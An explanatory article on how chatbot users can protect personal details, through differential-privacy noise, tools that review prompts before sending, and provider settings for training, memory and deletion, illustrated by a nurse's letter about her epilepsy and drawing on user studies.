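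A tool can instead measure the loss in answer quality on the prompt itself. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) used 384 prompts that each contained exactly five sensitive statements. The researchers generated one answer to the original prompt and another to a sanitised version, then scored both with a reward model, a program that rates the quality of answers. The drop in score is the loss caused by sanitising. Because the number of statements was fixed, they could see how this loss varied with the user's purpose and the kind of detail. To make this comparison without sending the original message, Benton's tool would need a model on her own computer, or one that had learned from many earlier comparisons which details a request like hers depends on.

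### How people rated the panel

Zhang and colleagues tested Adanonymizer with 36 people against an automatic version, a privacy slider without the quality axis, and a baseline that protected the text by adding random noise. Editing took 11.5 seconds on average with Adanonymizer, 31.7 seconds with the automatic version, 35.3 with the privacy slider and 101.8 with the noise baseline. Adanonymizer took less time than the automatic version even though people had to operate a control, perhaps because they had to repair what the automatic version got wrong. For the test as a whole, the researchers list a significant difference in time only against the noise baseline, so the time saved against the other two is less certain.

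Participants were more satisfied with Adanonymizer than with any of the alternatives. Over the whole test, however, Adanonymizer was rated significantly better on perceived control and transparency only when compared with the noise baseline, and perceived protection did not differ significantly between any of the tools. People who could drag a point around a panel did not reliably feel more in control than people whose software made the choices for them. With 36 participants, the test could have missed a modest benefit from the panel.

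The participants were also young and came from a university campus. They probably had more practice with unfamiliar software than most chatbot users, so a two-dimensional panel may suit them better. The noise baseline had fixed parameters, so the comparison tested only one amount of noise. The baseline's poor ratings are therefore weak evidence about a noise control that people can adjust themselves.

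### Epsilon as a setting

Such a control would normally adjust epsilon, the number that governs differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to guarantee a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a person from data that includes theirs. A smaller epsilon means more noise and more protection.

Randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing questions, is the simplest example. Suppose a survey asks Benton whether she has epilepsy and her phone replies for her. The phone gives the true answer with probability *q* and the false answer otherwise. Differential privacy applied on the user's own device requires that any reply the survey receives be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely from one person as from another, where *e* is about 2.718 and ε is epsilon. A person with epilepsy sends "yes" with probability *q*, and a person without it sends "yes" with probability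 1 − *q*. So *q*/(1 − *q*) can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, and the most truthful setting allowed is

*q* = *e*<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>)

The last column of this table shows how a "yes" would change the beliefs of someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that Benton has epilepsy.

| Epsilon | Chance of the true answer | How much likelier "yes" is from a person with epilepsy | Belief after a "yes" |
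|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 times | 15% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 times | 69% |

At epsilon 0 the reply is a coin toss and reveals nothing. At 3 Benton can still deny a "yes", but not very convincingly.

The survey's replies are still useful because researchers know how often phones send a false answer. If 5% of people have epilepsy, about 29% of the replies at epsilon 1 will be "yes", and researchers can use that 29% to estimate the true 5%. The estimate gets more accurate as more people reply. Benton's letter is a single text, so the noise can't be averaged out. If noise changes "epilepsy" to something else, Carol Reyes gets a letter about the wrong thing.

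Repeating a disclosure also weakens the protection. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which concerns the US census, gives an example where a guesser sees two noisy results. The odds of a correct guess can change by a factor of up to *e*<sup>2ε</sup>, which is 7.4 at epsilon 1, compared with 2.7 for one result. The change is often smaller because 39% of the time, at the same epsilon, one result is true and the other false, so they cancel out. Both are true 53% of the time and both are false 7% of the time. If Benton mentions her diagnosis in several chats, a setting that looked strict for a single message can become a loose one.

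### What noise does to a sentence

Unlike a yes-or-no survey reply, a prompt can contain any word in the language. One common approach scores every possible substitute for a word by how well it fits, then picks one at random, favoring better fits. In a standard version, a word's weight is *e* raised to the power of half of epsilon times its score. This example uses invented scores and a vocabulary of only five words to replace "epilepsy".

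| Substitute | Score | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 10 | Epsilon 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| epilepsy | 1.0 | 24% | 52% | 92% |
| seizures | 0.9 | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| migraine | 0.7 | 20% | 12% | under 1% |
| arthritis | 0.5 | 18% | 4% | under 1% |
| gardening | 0.1 | 15% | under 1% | under 1% |

At epsilon 1, the letter is almost as likely to contain "gardening" as "epilepsy". Epsilon 10 gives reasonable results here only because the list of words is short, and a real vocabulary has thousands of words that don't fit. With 10,000 more words as irrelevant as "gardening", the chance of keeping "epilepsy" would fall below 1% at epsilon 10 but stay at 92% at epsilon 50.

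This is why noise for text tends to need very large epsilons. *To share or not to share* (2023) gives 0.1 to 10 as the typical range for differential privacy in general. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods for rewriting text, each at four noise levels chosen so that the results were about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% similar in meaning to the original. A method that swaps individual words needed epsilons from 1.6 to 3. Another, which uses a language model to choose the replacements, needed 20 to 125. A method that has a model paraphrase the text needed 35 to 65. The last method, which converts the whole text into numbers, adds noise to them and writes a new text from the result, needed 300 to 1,400.

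The first method's small epsilon values don't make it safer, because its guarantee weakens for words that are further apart in meaning. An epsilon of 50 allows a reply to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely from one person as from another. This is a worst-case limit, and a real attacker may learn much less, but the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A user who learned to read epsilon on one method would badly misread the same number on another.

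### Explaining epsilon to people

Most people can't interpret an epsilon value without an explanation. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of how organisations could use the method in practice, argues that telling users a system is differentially private is meaningless without giving its epsilon, and that giving the epsilon is equally meaningless without saying how to interpret it. The review describes two kinds of explanation that researchers have tried. One gives the odds of an outcome with and without the person's data, and the other shows examples of the noisy output.

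For Benton's survey at epsilon 1, an explanation based on odds might read: "About 73 of 100 people who have epilepsy will appear to have it, and so will about 27 of 100 people who don't." This explains the protection without the formula, though readers still need some comfort with numbers.

Studies of such explanations have had mixed results. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a proposal for a privacy label, summarises several. One found that written descriptions did not effectively convey the guarantee. Another found that presenting the risk in numbers can improve understanding, but that people with low numeracy often struggled to follow it fully. Illustrations and animations did better in a further study, where diagrams of the data's path and heat maps of the noise significantly improved people's understanding of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Other researchers have tried everyday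 metaphors, such as blurring a photograph. The metaphor conveys, roughly correctly, that less detail means less information, but it leaves out the randomness, which in text can change a nurse's epilepsy to arthritis.

Meisenbacher and colleagues cite earlier findings that high-level descriptions can create false expectations. They also cite evidence that people understand noise better, and are more willing to share, when it is added on their own device than when a company adds it later. That would favour a chatbot tool, which can add the noise before sending. But another study they cite concluded that explanations sometimes have little effect on whether people share. *To share or not to share* asked laypeople which risks they would accept when giving text to a differentially private system, and their willingness to consent fell as the stated risk rose. The study did not show them how noise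 would change their text.

### Where people set the slider

Meisenbacher and colleagues let people see how noise changed a text, using a slider that did not show epsilon. They surveyed 721 people in 41 countries, most of them recruited through a paid site. Each person read ten short scenarios and moved a slider with five positions. The right-hand position showed the original text, and the other four showed noisy versions of it. In one scenario the person was asking ChatGPT about a medical condition, and in another they were booking a doctor's appointment through a chatbot.

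People chose the original text in 59.1% of their answers, the lightest noise in 22.5% and the strongest noise in 2.3%. Yet they described themselves as very concerned about privacy, averaging 6.18 out of 7 on a standard questionnaire. The instructions had told them that the noise would apply only to the stored copy of the text and would not affect the chatbot's reply, so the most obvious reason to avoid noise, a worse answer, did not apply.

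Some of them may have just left the slider where it was, because every scenario opened with the original text. Privacy Bird's designers had avoided a default because most people rarely change one. A few participants also said they were unsure they had understood the task. But readability clearly mattered, since people accepted more noise from the two methods that write fluent new text than from the two that swap words one at a time. One participant explained the choice by saying that "the other sentences on other points on the slider were not fully literate."

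The choice of method explained about 2% of the variation in where people set the slider, and the sensitivity of the text about 0.3%. People chose slightly more noise when the text included a medical condition and other personal details than when it included none. Giving a reason for collecting the data had even less effect. These were hypothetical choices about two medical scenarios, and nearly a third of the participants lived in South Africa, so we can't tell from them how much noise people would accept for their own words.

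*Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey in which 294 people saw an original text and three noisy rewritings of it, and were asked which one was most acceptable, considering both privacy and clarity. All three rewritings came from the same method at the same epsilon. Because noise is random, one setting can produce a readable sentence on one attempt and nonsense on the next, so the researchers ran each setting 50 times to find rewritings of differing quality. A slider that sets epsilon therefore controls only the odds of getting a good sentence.

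Participants picked the rewriting that scored best on meaning, fluency and readability 48.7% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. They often disagreed with each other, and the researchers concluded from their comments that people generally don't find such text acceptable. The researchers then used the choices to train the part of one noise method that turns the noisy numbers back into words. The retrained versions wrote more coherent and acceptable text, and did at least as well as before on tests of usefulness and privacy.

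## Reviewing each detail before sending

Laura Benton needed a letter that hid her name, age and city but kept her diagnosis, and no position on Adanonymizer's curve produced one. She can get it by deciding about each detail separately. Review tools highlight the personal information in a draft and let the user choose what to do with each item before sending the message. The highlight is a just-in-time notice, a warning shown at the moment of disclosure.

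### Benton's letter in Rescriber

Rescriber checks Benton's draft whenever she stops typing and shows an icon if it finds personal details. Clicking the icon opens a copy of the message with those details highlighted, and a panel where she can replace, abstract or restore any or all of them. Each change appears immediately in ChatGPT's message box, so she can read exactly what she is about to send.

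She replaces the two names with labels. For the hospital she chooses abstraction, which has a language model rewrite the message with the selected detail in more general terms and the rest unchanged. The letter doesn't need her age or city, and labels in their place would be no use either, so she deletes both by hand. She leaves the diagnosis alone. The message now reads:

> I'm [NAME1], a nurse at a hospital. Please write a letter to my manager, [NAME2], asking to be taken off night shifts because of my epilepsy.

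ChatGPT writes a letter from [NAME1] to [NAME2], and write-back puts the real names into it on Benton's screen. The extension also restores the names in her own sent message, and she can hover over one to see the label that ChatGPT received. The hospital's name isn't restored, because write-back recognises only labels and "a hospital" is not one. If the letter should name the hospital, replacement would have been the better choice.

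Benton could also have replaced "epilepsy" with a label. The provider would then learn only that Benton has some health condition. The finished letter would still give Carol Reyes the diagnosis, because write-back would restore it. But ChatGPT could not explain why night work is a problem.

### How each option goes wrong

Rescriber does not offer to replace details with fake ones, although some people do this themselves. Three of the 12 people who tested it had already given ChatGPT false details, and one had described an employee who had a baby as a friend. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that can replace a detail with a label, generalise it or fake it. The ten students who tried the panel ran into problems with all three methods.

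The panel replaced every name with the same label, so Benton's message would come from [Name] and ask for a letter to [Name]. One student who was using a chatbot to search a car contract left the names in so that it could tell the people apart. Numbering the labels avoids this problem, though Rescriber's users still got worse answers about a data table full of numbered labels.

Faking preserves the sense of a sentence better than a label does, but the panel gave everybody the same fake name. A letter from Benton to her manager might become a letter from Arron to Arron. Three students avoided faking for this reason. One of them instead asked the chatbot to replace everyone's name, which still sent the real names to the provider. The fake names also came back in the chatbot's answer, and the user had to correct them by hand. One student pointed out that a fake name may belong to a real person.

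The panel generalised an address to its state and ZIP code, and a date of birth to its year. A student whose document contained several addresses in one state noticed that they could become identical. Benton would have this problem if she asked to move from Mesquite Ridge to another hospital in Tucson, because both would become "a hospital" and her request would make no sense. Generalising can also hide too little, because a ZIP code and a birth year are still indirect identifiers.

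Users can't be sure how a language model will generalise a detail. Rescriber's GPT-4o version changed "KCMO", short for Kansas City, Missouri, to "major city in Midwest" on one attempt and "my city" on another. One tester was happy to replace Yonkers with "a city in NY", which still allowed local recommendations. Another rejected "State Park" as a substitute for downtown Troy. Zhou and colleagues think this unpredictability partly explains why testers used abstraction less than expected. One tester forgot the feature existed, and another mistook replacement for it.

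People who reword a message themselves often choose the less effective method. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants tried to rewrite texts so that a language model could no longer infer a personal fact, such as that the writer was married. In 60% of cases they paraphrased, changing the words but keeping the facts, and this blocked the inference only 37% of the time. They generalised, making the details less specific, in only 19% of cases, but this worked nearly 67% of the time. If Benton wrote "my seizure disorder" instead of "my epilepsy", she would be paraphrasing, and a model could easily infer her diagnosis.

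### The Rescriber study

Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber with 12 ChatGPT users in the United States. They accepted only people who already had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, and 11 of the 12 had previously tried to share less with it. This group was probably more receptive to such a tool than most chatbot users.

Each participant used Rescriber in four rounds. They brought one of their own prompts and received another from the researchers, which involved answering an email, analysing a data table or thanking a therapist. They edited each prompt twice, once with a version of Rescriber based on GPT-4o and once with a version based on the smaller Llama3-8B. The researchers varied the order and called the versions Model 1 and Model 2. After each round, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

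| | GPT-4o version | Llama3-8B version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces disclosure of unnecessary information (median rating) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reduces disclosure of my personal information | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Fewer privacy concerns than without it | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Would use it, if well designed | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Details hidden per successful attempt (average) | 8.0 | 4.1 |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that people saw the two versions as roughly equivalent. Yet participants using the Llama version hid about half as many details. Users had no list of what Rescriber should have found, so they had little besides its highlights to judge it by. These often marked details they hadn't considered sensitive. One participant was surprised to see the bookshop Barnes & Noble flagged, then realised there were few branches in the area named in the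 prompt. Another said either version was "a massive step up" from ChatGPT alone.

The ratings don't show that the two versions are equally reassuring. The medians were 4 to 5 on a five-point scale, which left little room for the better detector to score higher. A sample of 12 could also easily miss a real difference, and the Llama version scored lower on the two statements most directly about protection. The average number of hidden details can also mislead, because people hid about 30 details in the data table but only 1.3 in their own prompts. Many had chosen a less personal prompt than they would normally write because the researchers were recording the session.

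Participants noticed gaps mainly when one version flagged something that the other had missed. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest showing users the results of several detectors, to make clear that any one of them may be incomplete. They worry that people will otherwise rely on the tool, mistakenly believing that it removes everything.

The Llama version ran on a rented server during these interviews. In a separate test, eight people installed it on their own Apple computers and used it to write an email. Their median ratings were 6 out of 7 for meeting their requirements, 6.5 for comfort with its speed and 5 for ease of use.

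### A panel in a simulated ChatGPT

Rescriber's testers knew what they were testing, but Hadi Nezhad and colleagues didn't tell their ten computer science students that the study was about privacy. They wanted to see what people do when they are thinking about something else. The students used the simulated chatbot to classify emails, search contracts and draft messages in two video sessions, one to four days apart. The documents were full of personal information, and the researchers encouraged the students to treat them as real.

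The first session had no panel. Eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. Another left the "from" and "to" lines out of some emails but was including them by the later tasks. The tenth asked the chatbot only to explain a few terms. Nobody masked any details or opened the settings, where they could have opted out of training or switched off memory.

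In the second session, the panel appeared beside the chat when a student pressed send, before the message went out. It listed any names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. Three students masked every flagged item, five masked some, and one sent everything unchanged. The student who barely used the chatbot in either session ignored the panel. Four students also began to cut details by hand before pressing send, but only after seeing the panel at least once.

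The panel also had shortcuts to the training and memory settings, and five students used at least one of them. Both settings had been available in the first session, so their new position probably explains much of the difference in use. One student said she would opt out of training but decided to keep sharing after she read the description copied from ChatGPT, which explains the benefits of sharing and does not mention the risks.

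This comparison has weaknesses. The students always used the panel second, after they had practised, and a pop-up about sensitive information reveals much of a study's purpose. The students were also protecting invented details about other people. Still, several said afterwards that they had become more careful, and one was surprised at "how much data I was feeding the chatbots without knowing it."

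The students did learn some techniques. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), all ten said beforehand that they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out, but only three mentioned masking individual details. At least a week after the last session, all ten mentioned masking. Their ideas about why protection matters changed little. The panel included questions and answers on that subject, but only two students opened them and one read parts of them. These students paid attention to a notice about the message they were sending but mostly ignored general information about privacy, much as people ignore privacy policies.

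The students also didn't use the panel's most detailed control, which let them treat each name or address differently. Each time the panel appeared, every student who masked a type of information used the same method for all instances of that type. Many changed methods between messages, for example by using labels for names in one and fake names in another. Their choices therefore depended on the task, but choosing one method for each type of information seems to have been precise enough.

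The researchers had built the panel to catch every detail of its six types and ignore everything else, including health and financial information. A note at the bottom warned that the list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for missed details and removed them. Four others noticed a detail the panel had missed, such as a bank account number, or suspected there was one, but did nothing about it. In Benton's case, this panel would flag the two names but not her epilepsy.

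### Why people withhold or share

Both studies recorded people's reasons by asking them to think aloud. The most common reason was relevance, with students generally sharing a detail if they believed the chatbot needed it and masking it if they didn't. One replaced names and social security numbers with labels when asking about utilities in a housing contract, because those details couldn't affect the answer. Another kept the names in a set of emails so that the summaries would make sense. Some would stop masking if it reduced accuracy even slightly.

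But people are not very good at predicting the loss. One of Rescriber's testers thought ChatGPT would need the health information in a prompt, removed it anyway, and found the new answer about as good as the old one. Another removed health details from the letter to the therapist without worrying about the answer. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could help by asking only for what it needs. For example, when a student said he was about to paste in emails for classification, the chatbot could have told him to leave out the senders' details.

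People also considered how sensitive each detail was, but they disagreed about it. Social security numbers alarmed almost everyone who mentioned them. One student didn't consider a home address a serious privacy matter, while another was surprised that addresses and dates of birth might be. Rescriber's testers hid names most often, and several thought that hiding one or two key details was enough. A student made the same assumption when he copied an insurance document starting just below his name. The re-identification tests with census records suggest that hiding so few details is not enough.

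Students also shared information they considered public. One was happy to send a travel itinerary because anyone can look up the names of the venues. But the itinerary as a whole shows where a particular person will be on a particular day, which is not public.

The students also considered whose information it was, but this affected their decisions in different ways. One was more careful with her own phone number and date of birth than with other people's, and admitted that this was "not good". Another shared his own details because they were only his. A third, working on customer complaints, thought about what the company would want. If Benton reasons like the first student, her manager's name is the detail she is most likely to send unprotected, and Reyes is the only person involved who cannot see the panel.

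People may use the panel to mask details more because it is easy than because they are concerned about privacy. One student said he wouldn't normally remove such details, but did so because it took a single click. Another masked names that she was "usually fine with" sharing, for the same reason. Easy masking helps privacy as long as the tool is available. It also means that people who mask a detail may not have weighed the decision any more carefully than those who share it.

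One student stopped using the panel once he had opted out of training and switched off memory. He trusted the company to keep its promise because breaking it would cost the company a lot of money. But the provider still received his messages, so the settings gave him narrower protection than the panel had, and he could no longer check that it worked.

### Automatic masking and explained risks

Other tools require less of the user. Chong, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Casper* that people can't keep up the habit of examining every prompt by hand. Their browser extension, which runs entirely on the user's device, masks identifiers without asking about each one. When the user presses a key combination, it looks for fixed patterns, such as phone numbers, and for any words the user has listed. A small language program then finds names of people, places and organisations. The extension replaces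 each identifier with a unique placeholder or an invented name and keeps a table of the originals, so two people don't get the same fake name. A second key combination restores the originals in the answer.

Casper cannot always hide a sensitive topic by replacing words, because a prompt can reveal the topic without naming it. For example, a woman who writes that she feels sick in the mornings "at the 10th week" has revealed that she is pregnant. A language model on the user's computer therefore checks the prompt for topics such as medical or legal matters, and the user can add others. If it finds one, the user must acknowledge a warning before sending the prompt. Users can switch off the warnings about identifiers but not those about topics.

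For Benton, Casper would probably mask the two names, the hospital and Tucson automatically, then warn her that the message contains medical information. She would have to decide only about the detail that matters most. But the warning doesn't suggest an edit, so she would have to send the diagnosis or reword the message herself. Chong and colleagues measured detection on 4,000 synthetic prompts and did not test the tool with users, so their results don't show whether people would read the warning or dismiss it. They consider false alarms tolerable because Casper restores the original words in the answer. That works for a name in a letter, but not for a word that the answer depends on.

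In *CLEAR*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) focused on the notice. Their tool detects sensitive information in a message, summarises the relevant privacy policies and uses a language model to describe what could go wrong. In effect, it shortens the policy to what matters for one message. They tried it with ChatGPT and the Gemini plug-in in Gmail, and report that it was easy to use and helped people understand the risks. Rescriber's testers also valued help with editing, and one praised the extension for providing solutions "instead of just marking a word."

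### The work of deciding

Item-by-item review interrupts people. One of Rescriber's testers said he normally used ChatGPT by typing, pressing enter and typing again, and regretted that he would have to change this. Two students found it tedious that the panel kept appearing, particularly when it flagged names they didn't mind sharing. Users also have to learn how the tool works. Four students had trouble telling "anonymize", "retract", "generalize" and "fake" apart, and three at first believed that the panel had already masked the flagged details. Someone who kept that belief would disclose those details without realizing it.

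Bulk buttons reduce the work of reviewing, and people liked them in both studies. Few users would want to decide about each of 30 details in a table. But someone who selects everything with one click is no longer reviewing, and the tool works much like an automatic filter that needs permission. One of Rescriber's testers wanted a stricter tool and was disappointed that the extension helped to reduce disclosure but "doesn't necessarily force me to do that."

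Saved preferences might be a reasonable compromise. Two students asked for them, and every participant who masked details had at least one type of information that they always treated the same way, such as social security numbers. A tool could mask those automatically and ask only about the rest. Benton would then no longer have to think about names, and the panel would appear only for a detail like her epilepsy. But people may misjudge what they want. One student proposed a single button to mask everything, though his own choices had varied from task to task.

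Preferences also don't help with details the detector misses, and they might make the problem worse by giving users fewer reasons to reread the message. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest warning people about missed details when a message probably contains some, since a permanent note had little effect.

The evidence on how people use Rescriber and the panel comes from short sessions with few people. Rescriber's testers spent about an hour with it, while its pop-up was still new to them, and the students used the panel in a single session. Benton might have used her chatbot every day for a year, and neither study shows whether she would still be reading the highlights by then. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a larger experiment in which 188 people talked to an interview chatbot, compared AI-assisted editing, free editing and no editing, but it did not test review before each message.

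## Account-wide switches for training, memory and deletion

Laura Benton could instead send her message unedited and change her account settings. She only has to set an account-wide switch once, and it applies to every later conversation, so it doesn't depend on her still reading highlights a year later. But the provider still receives the whole message, and she has to trust it to respect the setting.

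### ChatGPT's settings in late 2026

ChatGPT's training switch, labeled "Improve the model for everyone", is in the settings menu under Data controls. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the switch is on by default for personal accounts, including paid ones. Business, university and healthcare accounts start with training off. People who switch it off keep their chat history.

If Benton switches it off before she asks for her letter, OpenAI's rules say the company won't train on the letter. But the switch covers only new conversations, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. If she isn't logged in, it covers only the browser she is using. Voice mode has a separate control, as does the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collects from a programmer's working environment. In sessions under Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive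 work, OpenAI may train on what people write even if they have opted out. It says this helps to prevent cyber misuse.

Feedback is the easiest exception to trigger. If Benton likes her letter and presses the thumbs-up button, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, including her diagnosis, even though she opted out.

Opting out of training also has little effect on who can read a user's chats. OpenAI says its staff or contractors may look at them to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve its models, and opting out removes only the last of these reasons.

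Memory has its own switches under Personalization. One covers details people have asked ChatGPT to remember, and the other lets it draw on past chats, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* Switching memory off doesn't stop training or disable safety features, which may still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations. While the training switch is on, OpenAI may train on saved memories as well as chats, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

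Temporary chat is closer to what many people probably expect of a privacy setting. OpenAI does not save the conversation in the chat history, create memories from it or use it for training, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In August 2026 OpenAI still said on its training page that these chats would not use memories either. By November users could choose a personalised temporary chat, which can draw on existing memories. If Benton had already told ChatGPT about her epilepsy, it could come up in a temporary chat that she thought had no access to what she had told it before.

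| Control | Starting position | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training switch | Training on | Training on new chats | Storage, access by staff for other reasons, training on chats the user rates |
| Memory switches | On in 2025 | Use of saved details or past chats to personalise answers | Storage of chats, training, some safety features |
| Temporary chat | Off; the user chooses it for each chat | History, new memories, training | Storage for up to 30 days; use of old memories if personalised |
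| Deleting a chat | The user deletes one chat or all of them | Access at once, and storage within 30 days | Copies kept for legal or security reasons, or already separated from the account |
| Shared link | None until the user makes one | Deleting the link ends access through it | Copies that other people have continued in their own accounts |

Archiving a chat only hides it from view. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, archiving does not change how long the company keeps the chat. It also does not change whether OpenAI can train on it.

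The settings can also be hard to find. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a user complained that one of the two memory switches had vanished from the phone, computer and web versions, and that support staff insisted it was still there. This is one person's account, and the cause is unclear.

### The same choice at other companies

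Other companies attach different conditions to the same choice. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages and screens of five services between 1 and 23 February. The study covers what companies say they do, because an outsider can't inspect their systems. Some settings may have changed since then.

| Service | Where the training switch is | What else changes when it is off |
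|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Nothing |
| Gemini | Google's activity controls, "Keep Activity" | Google stops saving chats to the user's history, but stores them for up to 72 hours |
| Claude | Privacy settings, "Help Improve Claude" | Storage falls from five years to 30 days |
| Grok | Separate settings on X and grok.com | Nothing stated |
| DeepSeek | The policy mentions an opt-out but not clearly where it is | Not stated |

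Training was on by default at the first four. DeepSeek's policy allowed training on conversations, but its public pages did not make the default clear.

Google's switch is the most demanding for users because it ties chat history to training. Someone who wants to reopen last week's chat to revise a letter has to leave Keep Activity on, which lets Google train on their chats. Outside the European Economic Area and the UK, switching it off also disables features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation. Christakis argues that a choice is less voluntary when opting out means losing features, and recommends that companies separate history, storage and training. ChatGPT already lets people keep their history without allowing training.

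Anthropic used to train on ordinary users' chats with Claude only if they had given feedback. In September 2025 it began training by default and put the new switch in a policy update that existing users had to accept by September 28. Users who preferred the old default now had to turn the switch off. Leaving it on also extended storage from 30 days to five years, although the longer period doesn't apply to conversations the user deletes.

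King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded 28 documents, mostly as these stood in May 2025, and concluded that after Anthropic's change all six companies appeared to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot because its privacy policies did not mention training on chats. Meta's documents described no clear way to opt out. The researchers report no clear way to opt out for Google in their text but list one in their table, which suggests how hard the documents are to read.

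Much of the important information was not in the main privacy policy. For OpenAI alone, King and colleagues had to read six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions. Most of the companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to these secondary pages. Someone who read the policy when signing up, and every later email, could still miss a change to how the company trains on chats.

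King and colleagues also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone". They think it makes people feel guilty about opting out, because doing so sounds like refusing to help others. They didn't test this on users, but one student who tried the review panel described in the previous section kept sharing after reading ChatGPT's description of the benefits. A label such as "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would describe the same setting without the appeal to helping others.

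All five services in Christakis's study reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users on screen. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats with Meta's assistant said they routinely saw details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

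ChatGPT's memory switch can now also affect which ads a user sees. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Christakis found that personalised ads were on by default and that, if memory was also on, ChatGPT used past chats and saved memories to choose them. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers. It offers separate controls for ads, which the training switch does not cover.

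### What "delete" and "forget" do

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, tested the data controls of Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi. They tried each control as a visitor, a free user and, where the platform sold subscriptions, a paying user. They also used a second account to check what the recipient of a shared chat would see. They found that the same word can mean different things in different places, which is probably still true even though companies have changed many screens since then.

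On ChatGPT, chats and the memories made from them had to be deleted separately, so if Benton wanted her diagnosis gone, she would have to remove it from both places. ChatGPT displayed a notice about this when a user deleted a chat. On Character.ai, "Remove" only hid a character and its conversations, which the user could bring back later. Deleting a chat disabled any public link to it on ChatGPT but not on Gemini. Pi had no option to delete chats.

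Only Character.ai let people delete a single message, and Gemini let them delete a question together with its answer. The other services let them delete only whole conversations, so someone who regretted one sentence in a long and useful chat had to lose all of it or leave the sentence there.

Users could also tell ChatGPT and Gemini in ordinary language to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT showed a small notice when it had updated its memory. This is easier than searching through menus but less precise. If Benton writes "forget that I have epilepsy", she may expect the diagnosis to disappear from the memory, the conversation and OpenAI's records. But the request affects only the memory, and her message adds another mention of epilepsy to the stored chat.

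Li and colleagues found such requests only for memory and for customised chatbots. A user who typed "please don't train on this" would not have changed the training switch, even if the chatbot agreed. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask what the user means, confirm before acting, and accept requests about training too. That would help only if the chatbot could change the setting and show the user that it had.

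### Settings that did not do what people expected

Sharing has caused some of the clearest failures. At the time of the walkthrough, a ChatGPT user who made a link to a conversation could also tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which let search engines list the page. In 2025 people were shocked to find ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, and OpenAI removed the feature after the backlash. Users had made a choice in the narrow sense by ticking the box, but someone who wants to show a chat to a friend may not expect strangers to find it through a search. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines list chats that Nova users had shared. Amazon removed the user's name, but that would do little to protect a letter like Benton's.

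Deletion failed in a different way in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs as evidence in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. TechSpot's *OpenAI warns ChatGPT logs will be retained "indefinitely," blames court order* reported that the order covered chats the company would normally have deleted after 30 days. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats for some time before many users found out. One of them wrote on X that their deleted chats were "actually not deleted", in a post with more than a million views.

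OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the publishers' demand excessive. OpenAI also told users that the order did not affect their training settings, including opt-outs. But the order did override deletion, the setting people were most likely to see as final. OpenAI had accurately disclosed an exception for legal obligations, as its current pages still do, but few people think of a lawsuit between other parties when they press delete.

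### How 354 people rated nine controls

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked which of these controls matter to people who confide in chatbots. They first searched Apple's App Store in August and September 2025 and found 344 suitable chatbot apps. They examined the 34 most popular, then random batches of the rest until two batches in a row contained no new controls. After examining 87 apps, they had a list of nine controls, all available for free.

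They then recruited 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant rated four of the nine controls, chosen at random. For each control, participants read a one-sentence description based on the apps' own wording, then imagined using a new chatbot with that control for anxiety, low mood or trouble in a relationship. On a seven-point scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase", they rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how well they expected it to support them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three topics.

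This table gives the results of the statistical model. Deleting a conversation is the reference point, with a value of zero, so a negative number means people rated a control less favourably than deletion.

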